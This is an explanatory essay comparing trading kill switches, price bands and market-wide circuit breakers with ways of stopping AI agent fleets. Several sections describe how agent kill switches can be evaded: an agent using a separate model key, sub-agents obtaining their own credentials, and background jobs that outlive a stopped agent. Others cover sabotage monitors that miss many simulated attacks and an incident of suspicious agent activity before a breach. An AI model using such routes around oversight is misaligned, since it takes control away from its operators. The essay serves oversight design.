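The trading firm is closest to the program. In the EU, *Article 12 Kill functionality* requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders on every market immediately, and to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. In the United States, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* suggests that firms be able to disable an algorithm in very few steps. Traders may be slow to admit that their strategy is broken, so it helps if someone else can stop it. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from a futures industry trade association, describes switches that both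 the trader and a risk manager can use.

A broker can cut off a client that fails to stop itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires brokers that give clients direct access to a market to have systems that can block or cancel orders automatically. Brokers can also act by hand. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a screen that cancels waiting orders by customer, trader, contract or algorithm after the user confirms. FIA says that a client shouldn't be able to override a kill switch that its broker has used.

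Exchanges offer switches to trading firms and to their clearing firms, which guarantee the trades and may have to pay if a trading firm can't. The details differ, as the rules of three exchanges show:

| Exchange | What sets it off | What it stops | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | Automatic at a credit limit, or a request from the trading firm or an authorised clearing firm | New orders, and waiting orders too if the firm chose that | With the trading firm's consent, and the clearing firm's if they agreed on that |
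| Nasdaq | Automatic when the day's trades, or trades plus open orders, pass the firm's limit | New orders and nearly all waiting ones | The firm telephones Nasdaq's trading desk |
| Cboe Futures Exchange | The trading firm or clearing firm activates it | New orders, and waiting orders if the firm chooses | The exchange's trading desk resets it, or the system restarts for the next trading segment |

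NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* require a firm that sets a credit limit to choose in advance whether a breach leads to a warning, a block, or a block with cancellations. Nasdaq emails the firm when it reaches 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of a limit. The automatic reset in Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* is risky if nobody has fixed the program by the next segment.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires European exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders without a request, for example when the order book contains erroneous duplicates. At BrokerTec, a bond trading venue, a clearing house or regulator can also start the process, according to CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019).

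An exchange's kill switch works quickly but covers only part of a firm's trading. The switch described in CME Group's *Kill Switch* blocks new orders in under a second, though cancelling existing orders can take longer. Nasdaq's switch doesn't cancel orders that Nasdaq has passed on to other exchanges. Each of Nasdaq's three stock markets also has a separate limit, so a firm that exceeds its limit on one can keep trading on the other two.

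The choice of trigger also matters. A limit on the total value of a day's trades has to leave room for the firm's busiest ordinary day, so a firm as large as Knight could have traded a great deal before reaching it. A working limit on the account for unmatched trades could have stopped the router within seconds. For an agent that issues refunds, the equivalent would be an automatic stop when refunds outnumber customers' requests for them. Nobody would have to judge whether any particular refund is suspicious.

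### When the connection drops

A market maker that loses its connection to an exchange can't replace its outdated quotes, so many exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect. The market maker's system sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and if it stops, the exchange tries to cancel all orders sent through that connection. If the market maker's own network has failed, this may be the only automatic way to cancel them.

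FIA wants cancel-on-disconnect to be optional because it can add risk. Suppose a firm has an order to sell shares if the price reaches $21. If the firm's connection drops for a minute and the exchange cancels the order, the firm may miss the sale. Clients that trade through a broker's system typically can't pass the cancellation through to the exchange and have to call the broker.

An operator could build something similar by giving agents credentials that expire after five minutes unless its monitoring system renews them. An agent that the monitor lost track of would lose its access without anyone acting. But a monitoring failure longer than five minutes would stop the whole fleet.

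Firms have to test such controls before they need them. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading require an annual self-assessment and stress testing. In 2013, examiners asked American firms who was responsible for their kill switches, when they would use them and whether they tested them, according to questions published by Securities Lawyer 101. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells a kill switch for AI agents, advises customers to practise both stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing live work. Practising the restart helps because staff can order a stop much more easily if they trust that they can undo it.

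### The cost of stopping a healthy program

A kill switch cancels orders but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. Suppose an options market maker has sold options on 100,000 shares and needs to buy 50,000 shares to protect itself against a price rise. It has bought 10,000 when someone stops its program by mistake. If the stock then rises by $1, the firm loses about $40,000 that the other 40,000 shares would have covered. FIA notes that some kill switches therefore still accept orders that reduce risk. Identifying those orders is difficult if the firm hedges on a different exchange.

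When a kill switch stops a firm, other traders lose too, because they have fewer bids and offers to trade against. At the New York Stock Exchange, a designated market maker has special duties in a stock, including helping with its auctions. If the exchange blocks the firm for breaching its credit limit, the firm can still run an auction but can't add its own orders. After Knight's failure, some industry experts warned that kill switches could backfire (*Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*). The effect depends largely on how many firms stop at once, since one market maker's absence matters much less when nine others are still quoting.

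These costs make staff hesitate, sometimes with good reason. Let p be the probability that a program really is malfunctioning, L the loss per minute if it is, t the number of minutes needed to find out, and C the cost of stopping a healthy program. Stopping at once is cheaper on average if pLt is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + Lt)

Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. If checking whether the fault was real would have taken ten minutes and a needless stop would have cost $5 million (an invented figure), Knight should have disconnected the router even if the chance of a real fault was only 5%. For an agent that may be wasting $2 a minute, with the same ten-minute check and a needless stop costing $100, stopping first makes sense only if the chance of a real fault is above 83%, so the operator should usually investigate first.

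People under pressure probably won't do this calculation, and they may expect more blame for stopping needlessly than for waiting briefly. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert about suspicious agent activity on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to the most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These changes help with hesitation, but the process is still slow. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two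 weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools are designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before the pause, longer than the 45 minutes that Knight's whole disaster took. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

### What agent kill switches cut off

A trading firm's orders all have to reach an exchange, which can refuse them. An AI agent depends on several things, and an operator can take away any of them:

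| What the operator cuts off | Effect on the agent | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It can't produce its next step | Tool calls it has already sent |
| Credentials | It can't log in to services | Sessions that are already open |
| Tools | It can't use the tools in question | Work with other tools |
| Network | It can't reach anything outside its machine | Jobs it has scheduled on other companies' systems |
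| Computing power | It stops running | Copies on other machines |

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works mainly by cutting off an agent's access to its model. Agents send their requests through a gateway, and MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that the switch blocks the chosen agent's identity there. A separate AI-based tool can flag suspicious agents, but a person must review the case before anything is blocked. The method works whatever tools the agent uses, because the agent can't decide on its next step without the model. But the operator must register the agent beforehand and install the switch on every gateway it uses. An agent with a separate key to the same model could get around the switch.

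Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes MuleSoft's product alongside efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has focused more on detecting sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Of the 40 simulated attacks in its tests with Claude Opus 4.6, the monitor missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. A kill switch that depends on such a monitor would often not be triggered.

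Other products cut off credentials or tools. Okta, which manages companies' logins, has no automatic switch for agents. An administrator has to disable three components by hand, and even then the agent's existing access tokens keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. If a token lasts an hour and the agent acts every five seconds, it could take up to 720 more actions. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes how to cut off access to Elastic's agent tools immediately, either for one user's connection or for everyone using the same client program.

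More precise switches make a mistaken stop less disruptive. GitHub announced in *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) that administrators can now revoke one type of credential, where the emergency control previously revoked all of a user's credentials. MuleSoft's product lets an operator stop a single request, a conversation, an agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft argues that this will make operators act earlier, since a false alarm would cause only a few seconds of downtime. That argument is more convincing for an agent that summarises documents than for one about to bid in an auction, which could miss its bid in those seconds.

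A person still has to trigger most of these switches. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reported that Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. An operator could automate small, reversible stops, such as pausing one agent that exceeds its spending limit, and leave larger stops to staff.

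### Stopping at guest 120

Suppose a hotel has flooded and an agent has to move its 300 guests to other hotels. For each guest, the agent books a new room, cancels the old one and emails the guest. Just after the agent books guest 120's new room, and before it cancels the old one, the operator notices that it has been booking rooms at twice the permitted price and stops it.

Guest 120 has two rooms and has not been emailed, and another 180 guests are still due to arrive at a flooded hotel. As with the market maker's missing 40,000 shares, the problem arises because the operator stopped a faulty program that was also doing necessary work. Someone has to take over that work quickly, starting with the guests who arrive that night.

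The order of the steps determines how much damage a stop can do. If the agent had cancelled each old room before booking the new one, a stop between them would have left guest 120 without a room. Developers should arrange an agent's work so that a stop between any two steps leaves a tolerable state.

The operator could also have let the agent finish with guest 120 before stopping it. MuleSoft offers both a soft stop, which it describes as letting work in progress finish, and a hard stop. A soft stop would have cost nothing extra here, since the agent had already booked the expensive room. If the agent had been emailing guests' passport details to a stranger, the operator would have needed a hard stop.

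Restarting a stopped job can repeat an action the first agent already took. Suppose the operator cut off the agent after it sent the booking request but before the hotel replied. The log shows a request and no result, so a new agent may book the room again. To prevent this, the first agent can attach a reference such as "guest-120-move" to its request, and the hotel's system can reject a second booking with the same reference. If the hotel's system doesn't support that, the operator has to check with the hotel before anyone restarts the job.

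MuleSoft says that restoring a stopped agent returns it to its exact earlier state. But the world will have changed in the meantime. Other people may have taken the rooms it was about to book, and some guests may have made their own arrangements. A restored agent should therefore check its information again before it continues. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done, so the 120 overpriced bookings have to be dealt with separately.

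### Copies and sub-agents

Suppose the agent had started four sub-agents to book rooms for some of the guests. If the operator stops only the first agent, the sub-agents may go on booking overpriced rooms. MuleSoft's switch matches the blocked agent's identifier exactly, so it will miss a sub-agent registered under a different one.

A firm on the New York Stock Exchange can divide its trading among several sub-identifiers, but if it breaches a limit set for the firm as a whole, the exchange blocks all of them. An operator of agents could do the same by giving each sub-agent a credential derived from its parent's, so that revoking the parent's credential also revokes the sub-agents'. This fails if a sub-agent can obtain a credential of its own, for instance by opening a new account with an outside service.

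Background jobs can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Advice on the website of ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' internal workflows, is for administrators to search for certain background jobs and end them, then find agent plans stuck "In Progress" and cancel those too. An operator with thousands of agents would need software to do this search, and a complete record of which agent started each job.

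Shutting down the computers would stop every copy that ran on them, but large AI systems run across many machines, and Axios points out that no single switch turns them all off. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed advanced AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off an AI system's computing power. It says that existing versions of this technology would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all cutting-edge chips. Axios also reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them.

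An operator that can't list all its running agents can still block everything and then readmit the agents it has checked. MuleSoft offers this as a fleet-wide halt. Blocking everything also stops the healthy agents, so by the calculation above it makes sense only when the possible loss is large. It would have made sense at Knight, where the staff didn't know which server was at fault but could have stopped the unwanted orders by disconnecting all eight.

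## Price bands and pauses in single stocks

American exchanges limit how fast the price of each stock can move, whoever is trading it. The limits address the case where a price collapses because many programs are selling at once and none of them is faulty. A kill switch doesn't help then, because it stops only one firm. The exchanges and FINRA devised the system, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), after the Flash Crash of May 2010 and introduced it in stages from April 2013.

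### How the bands work

Two data processors, which combine the prices from all the exchanges, calculate a lower and an upper price band for each stock. They start from a reference price, the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes, and subtract and add a fixed percentage. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's stock with a reference price of $25.00 and a percentage of 5%:

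$25.00 ± (5% × $25.00) = $23.75 and $26.25

No exchange or dealer may trade the stock outside that range.

The processors replace the reference price, and so move the bands, only if it has been in force for at least 30 seconds and the latest five-minute average is at least 1% away from it. If the average falls from $25 to $24.80, which is 0.8% lower, the bands stay where they are. If it falls to $24.60, the new bands are $23.37 and $25.83. A stock that falls slowly can therefore lose half its value in a day without touching its lower band.

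The percentage depends on the stock's price and tier. Tier 1 contains the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds and the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large companies. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

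In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for Tier 1 and for the cheaper Tier 2 stocks.

A stock enters a limit state when the best offer falls to the lower band or the best bid rises to the upper one. Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at the band. If any remain, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

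### Fifteen seconds to find a buyer

Suppose a program tries to sell 20,000 shares of the $25.00 stock when few bids are waiting. The first 12,000 shares use up every bid down to $23.75. The program can't sell the rest for less than that, so it offers them at $23.75, and the limit state begins.

If nothing has happened to the company, other traders see shares on sale for 5% less than they cost a minute ago, and somebody probably buys all 8,000 within a few seconds. Trading then continues. But if the company has just announced that its main drug failed in a trial, nobody wants the shares at $23.75. The offer is still there after 15 seconds, so trading pauses, which gives people time to read the news and decide what the company is worth.

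The band detects only that the price has moved far and fast. Waiting adds better evidence by showing whether anyone will risk money on the price being wrong. It is also fairly safe, because nobody can trade below $23.75 in the meantime.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, and 10,763 of them (11.1%) led to pauses. If every limit state had led straight to a five-minute pause, the pauses would have totaled about 8,100 hours. The actual pauses totaled about 900 hours, and the limit states that ended without a pause added at most 360 hours. These figures somewhat overstate the time saved, because one stock can enter several limit states within five minutes.

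The single-stock circuit breakers that exchanges used from June 2010 paused a stock for at least five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. They reacted to completed trades, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in the stock for everyone. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) instead reacts to bids and offers and blocks the mistaken trade.

Most pauses still occur in the stocks of smaller companies. Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more made up 41% of all securities in 2025 but had about 65% of the pauses, even though their bands are twice as wide as those of large companies. The roughly 1,000 companies in Tier 1 together had fewer than one pause a day.

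### Needless pauses

A 15-second wait before a pause can't filter out a shortage of buyers that lasts 40 seconds. In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) studied the system's early years and found that after a pause, prices went back inside the bands that had applied before it. If news had changed what the stocks were worth, more of the prices should have settled outside those bands. They concluded that temporary shortages of buyers or sellers had caused some of the pauses.

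The recovery in prices after those pauses doesn't prove that the pauses were useless. A pause is supposed to give buyers time to come back, so one would also expect prices to recover if the pauses had worked. To find out whether they helped, one would need to compare these stocks with similar ones that hit their bands and kept trading.

The bands should have prevented many mistaken trades, but Moise and Flaherty found no fall in cancelled trades compared with the earlier circuit breakers. Their data didn't distinguish trades that exchanges cancelled as clear mistakes from trades cancelled for other reasons, and they compared two periods of only about four months each. Pauses became rarer in Tier 1 and more frequent in Tier 2.

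Other research on price limits is divided. In studies that Moise and Flaherty review, Brogaard and Roshak (2016) found that the earlier circuit breakers reduced extreme price moves but made prices less efficient. Jiang and colleagues (2009) found that when trading in one stock stopped, the gap between bids and offers widened in related stocks. A sensible pause in one security can therefore make trading harder in another. In August 2015, American exchanges paused hundreds of closely related securities in one morning.

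### 24 August 2015

On Monday, 24 August 2015, US stocks opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. By 9:35, five minutes into the session, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 was 7.8% below Friday's close. Exchanges declared 1,278 trading pauses that day, compared with an average of 43 a day in 2025.

Accounts differ on how many securities were paused on August 24. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* places all 1,278 pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds. But the SEC's figures, reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, put 1,058 of the pauses in exchange-traded products and 220 in other securities. An early count in Business Recorder was more than 1,250 pauses in 455 stocks and funds. These counts are consistent if 327 is the number of exchange-traded products alone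 and the total number of securities paused was slightly above 455.

The funds did so badly partly because of how traders price them. Shares in an exchange-traded fund trade like stocks, and their price normally stays close to the value of the fund's holdings because traders profit from any gap. If the fund is cheaper than its holdings, they buy the fund and sell the holdings. To do this, they have to know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade them.

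On the morning of August 24th, 2015, traders often lacked reliable prices. The New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks by 9:35, according to the part of the SEC's research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The published S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so until about 9:42 it was much higher than actual trading prices implied. Traders who couldn't tell what a fund was worth had good reason to withdraw. The number of fund shares offered or sought near the best price fell by more than 90%, just as sell orders surged. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to this combination.

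Once exchanges began pausing funds, correcting their prices became even harder. A trader who bought an underpriced fund and sold its holdings might be unable to sell the fund for five minutes, while the prices of the holdings kept changing. ICI, the fund industry's association, also blames exchanges for failing to coordinate how they reopened the funds.

SPY, VOO and IVV all track the S&P 500 and own the same stocks. According to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the price of index futures, and the gap between their bids and offers was about six times its usual size. Exchanges paused IVV twice, and between the two pauses its gap reached more than 250 times the average. The funds' holdings can't explain this difference, and the pauses can't explain all of it, since trading in a fund must already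 be disrupted before its price hits the band.

The bands can also slow a recovery, because the reopening price after a pause becomes the new reference price, even if it is far too low. Suppose a fund holds stocks worth $50 per share but reopens at $35. With a 5% band, it can rise only to $36.75 before the next limit state. If it reopened at the upper band after every pause, it would need seven pauses, or 35 minutes, to get back to about $50. Exchanges paused one fund 11 times that day.

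### The wrong opening price

Many needless pauses on ordinary days also came from a bad reference price. At 9:30 there is no five-minute average yet, so the processors normally use the price of the stock's first trade. For some small stocks, which have no opening trade, they used to take the midpoint between the first bid and the first offer, which can be far apart.

Suppose a Tier 2 stock closed at $12.00, and the next morning the only bid was $11.90 and the only offer was $20.10, from somebody who didn't expect to sell. The midpoint was $16.00. At the time, exchanges doubled the bands for the first 15 minutes, so the band was 20% around that midpoint and the lower limit was $12.80. A seller willing to take $12.00 couldn't offer the shares for less than $12.80, and when she offered them at that price, the limit state began. Although nothing had happened to the stock, nobody wanted to pay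 $12.80 for it, so 15 seconds later the exchange paused trading.

In April 2016 the SEC approved Amendment 10, which has the processors use the previous day's closing price when there is no opening trade. In the example, the bands become $9.60 and $14.40, and she can sell at $12.00. The change was meant to prevent pauses that were "not indicative of extraordinary volatility", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses*.

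Pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the amendment, according to Hughes in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*. They fell most in Tier 2 and in the first half hour of trading, where a bad opening price would have done the most damage, so the amendment is a much more likely cause than a generally calmer market.

Limit states have also become far rarer. Moise and Flaherty counted about 960,000, nearly all in less than four months of 2014, which is roughly ten times as many as in all of 2025. Pauses have been increasing again, by 12.8% in 2024 and 22.5% in 2025. Only 17% of the 2025 pauses came in the first 15 minutes of trading, so bad opening prices can't explain most of them.

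Correcting the baseline removed the false alarms without weakening the limit. Widening the bands instead would have required a band of more than 25% in the example, and a stock that really was collapsing could then have lost a quarter of its value before anything stopped it. An operator whose agents set off too many alarms should check what the monitor is comparing them with before raising the thresholds.

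### Slowing an agent before stopping it

An operator could apply the same sequence of band, wait and pause to a single AI agent. Suppose an agent usually issues about ten refunds an hour, and the operator sets a limit of thirty. When the agent tries to issue a thirty-first within the hour, the harness holds that refund but lets the agent continue its other work. If there is no good explanation after a minute, the harness pauses the agent and calls a person.

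Holding the refund is essential because a system that only sent an alert would lose money throughout the wait, and the operator would then be right to want a shorter wait.

The wait is harder to copy. In a stock market, other traders can end a limit state by buying and have a reason to do so, but nobody profits from showing that an agent's refunds are legitimate. If nothing happens during the minute, the wait filters out only bursts that end by themselves. The harness therefore has to use the time to look for evidence, such as the number of customers who have asked for refunds in the past hour. If a product recall has produced 200 requests, the harness can raise the limit and release the refund. A slower AI model could examine less clear-cut cases within the minute.

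Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which is already a simple two-stage trigger. Anthropic's published error rates are for single actions, so they don't show whether three is a good number.

Tests of other agent monitors, such as Barclays' probes, have the same gap. They measure how well a signal predicts an agent's next action, but not how often an agent would hit an activity limit or how many of those cases would end in a pause. The LULD Plan Operating Committee publishes the equivalent figures for stocks every year, and fleet operators would need similar figures to tune a two-stage trigger.

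### What could replace price

Where agents trade or set prices, a band can apply to price directly. An online marketplace could keep each product within 10% of its average price over the past hour and hold any change that went further. This would slow down rival shops' pricing agents that keep undercutting each other, even though none of them is faulty. LULD similarly pauses trading in a stock rather than blocking a particular trader.

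For most other work, an operator would have to choose among imperfect measures:

| Measure | Possible problem behind a jump | Harmless cause of the same jump |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per minute | The agent is stuck in a loop | It has started a large job |
| Money committed per hour | It is ordering things nobody wants | The company is restocking for the holidays |
| New email recipients per hour | It is leaking data | It is inviting people to a conference |
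| Share of tool calls that fail | It is looking for a way around a block | A supplier's website is down |
| Refunds per customer request | It is refunding people who didn't ask | One customer returned several items |

The last measure looks the most promising. The number of refunds rises and falls with the workload, but the number per request should stay close to one both on a quiet day and during a recall. This measure also relies on a record that the agent doesn't write. But somebody has to find a suitable ratio for every kind of job, and some jobs, such as research or programming, may not have one.

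A limit on a shared resource would catch problems that don't show up in any single agent's figures. If 500 agents each delete three files from the same database within a minute, each agent looks normal, but the database loses 1,500 files. Its owner could pause further deletions from any agent. That pause could cause problems like those funds had in 2015, because other agents may depend on the database. If they can still read it during the pause, they may act on files that should already be gone.

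### A baseline for varied work

LULD's percentages would be far too narrow for most individual agents. If an agent makes an average of 20 tool calls every five minutes, and the calls are independent, the count typically varies by about √20, or 4.5 calls. That is 22% of the average, so the count would fall outside a 5% band about three times in four. For a fleet of 1,000 of these agents, the average is 20,000 calls and the typical variation is √20,000, or about 141 calls, which is 0.7% of the average. A 5% band could therefore work for the fleet as a whole, though less well if the agents tend to be busy at the same time. But it would miss a single agent that jumped from 20 calls to 400, because that adds less than 2% to the total, so the operator needs a wide band for each agent as well as the narrow one for the fleet.

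A baseline that follows recent activity also misses gradual change. An agent that sends 4% more emails every five minutes would stay within a 5% band around its recent average, but after eight hours it would be sending about 43 times as many as at the start. Exchanges accept this for stock prices because a slow fall may reflect what investors think of the company. Operators of agents should add a fixed daily cap.

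An agent starting a new job has no current activity to compare against, like a stock that has not had its opening trade. The previous run of the same job is a reasonable first baseline, much like yesterday's closing price. When the size of the job is known, the operator can use it to set a better baseline. The agent that moved 300 guests out of a flooded hotel may normally book five rooms a day, so judged by its history, it would seem to be badly malfunctioning. The guest list shows that it should make about 300 bookings and that a 301st would be worth checking.

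Exchanges will start overnight trading late on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). They have little data on how stocks will behave at that hour, and they plan to begin with wide, fixed price bands, according to Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026). The bands are based on two reference prices, the official close and the last trade before 7:45 p.m. The lower band is usually 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is usually 20% above the higher one. Suppose a stock closes at $50 and good news lifts it to $60 by 7:45. The bands are then $40 and $72. If they depended on the close alone, the upper band would be $60 and the stock would start the night at its limit.

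Trading will not pause automatically overnight, because the exchanges expect too few traders to hold a proper reopening auction. Instead, they will reject orders outside the bands, and a stock's main exchange can stop trading in it for the rest of the night. The exchanges estimate that the bands will affect about one security a day, based on trades at an existing overnight venue. That venue rejects orders more than 20% from its own reference price, so the exchanges had to guess how many orders it had turned away. They plan to study the results in 2027 and then introduce bands that move with the market and may be narrower. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the first phase in August.

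The same approach would suit a new agent fleet. The operator could begin with wide limits that hold only extreme actions, record how often agents reach them, and then narrow them for each type of job. If the provider replaces the model, the old records may no longer describe normal behaviour, so the operator should widen the limits again until it has new records.

When a paused agent restarts, the monitor's baseline should also account for the work that built up during the pause. Suppose an agent that pays ten invoices an hour has been paused for six hours. It now has sixty to catch up on, and if the baseline is still ten an hour, the monitor will probably pause the agent again, just as a 5% band would keep stopping the fund that reopened at $35. The operator can avoid this by adding the backlog to the baseline.

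Comparing agents with one another can help distinguish a fault in one agent from a shared cause. IVV's price looked wrong next to SPY's and VOO's, even while the index was out of date. Likewise, if one of fifty invoice agents suddenly has a third of its payments rejected, the fault is probably in that agent or its task. If all fifty do, the bank's system may be down, and pausing payments to that bank makes more sense than sending staff fifty alerts. But if all fifty agents run on the same model and make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

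## Halting the whole market

Price bands treat each stock separately, which doesn't suit a day when nearly everything is falling for the same reason. American exchanges therefore also have a rule that stops trading in all stocks and stock options at once. It took effect in 1988 and had halted the market on only five days by the end of 2020.

### Three triggers

The rule compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. If the index closed at 5,000, the triggers for the next day are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can begin in the last 35 minutes of trading.

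The exchanges have changed these levels several times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The first version followed the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force argued that markets under such strain stop working anyway, and that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

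| Year | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 Dow points (12%) | 400 points (19%) | None |
| 1997 | 350 Dow points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | None |
| 1998 | 10% fall in the Dow | 20% | 30% |
| 2012 | 7% fall in the S&P 500 | 13% | 20% |

The early triggers were set in points, so as the Dow rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to halt trading. By 27 October 1997, the first trigger, a fall of 350 points, was only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen that far by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow dropped another 200 points and reached the second trigger at 3:30, which closed the market for the day.

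SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen as far as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence of a shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The industry suspected that the two triggers were too close together, and that traders had sold after the first halt partly because the second would shut them out until the next day. In 1998 the exchanges switched the triggers to percentages and raised the first to 10%.

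The 10% threshold for a first-level halt proved too high in the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because the rule allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. The present levels are roughly a compromise between those of 1997 and 1998.

An operator that caps its fleet's total activity at a fixed number will have the same problem the exchanges had when they set their halt thresholds in points. A limit of a million tool calls an hour is generous for a fleet that makes 200,000, but it will keep stopping the fleet once it has grown to 950,000.

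### March 2020

The first trigger stopped the market four times in eight trading days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study what had happened. They set up the working group with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. These organisations know the market as well as anyone, but the exchanges and FINRA were judging their own rule.

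The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market "without causing harm". All 9,000-plus stocks and funds stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock resumed trading within 15 minutes of each halt's end. Prices also became steadier after trading resumed, and changed from second to second about as much as on other volatile days that spring.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the group says the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day. Prices would probably have become steadier by ten o'clock without a halt. The group compared the four days with January 2020 and with the other volatile days of that spring. It couldn't compare them with a day on which the index fell 7% and trading continued, because the rule halts trading after such a fall.

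Other studies of the same four days are mostly favourable. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, by researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade association, found that selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper after the halts. But firms that supply bids and offers were more reluctant to return than after a pause in a single stock, according to the federation's *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between bids and offers increased just after reopening, though investors also bought more of the stocks that had fallen most. It used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in one group with the change in another, which is better than a simple before-and-after comparison. But no American stock kept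 trading through the halts to show what would have happened without them.

### China's four days

China introduced its own market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 45% in three months of 2015. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index hit the 5% trigger at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On 7 January the index hit the 5% trigger at 9:42 a.m. and the second trigger at 9:58, so the market was open for about 13 minutes in all. The Chinese regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the breaker had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies.

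The breaker may not have been the only cause. According to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017), a ban on sales by shareholders with more than 5% of a company was about to expire, and some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. That gave other investors good reason to sell first.

Still, the design looks poor in light of the American experience. China's triggers were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day. The American triggers of October 1997 were less than three percentage points apart, and reaching the second late in the day also ended trading until the next day. The exchanges abandoned those triggers within months.

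### The magnet effect

Critics of China's breaker blamed the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a halt makes traders rush to sell, which causes the halt. Suppose a fund has to sell 600,000 shares by the end of the day to repay investors who are leaving. It would normally sell 100,000 every half hour to avoid pushing the price down. If the index is approaching a trigger that would close the market for the day, the fund may sell all 600,000 immediately. When many funds do the same, the index reaches a trigger it might otherwise have missed.

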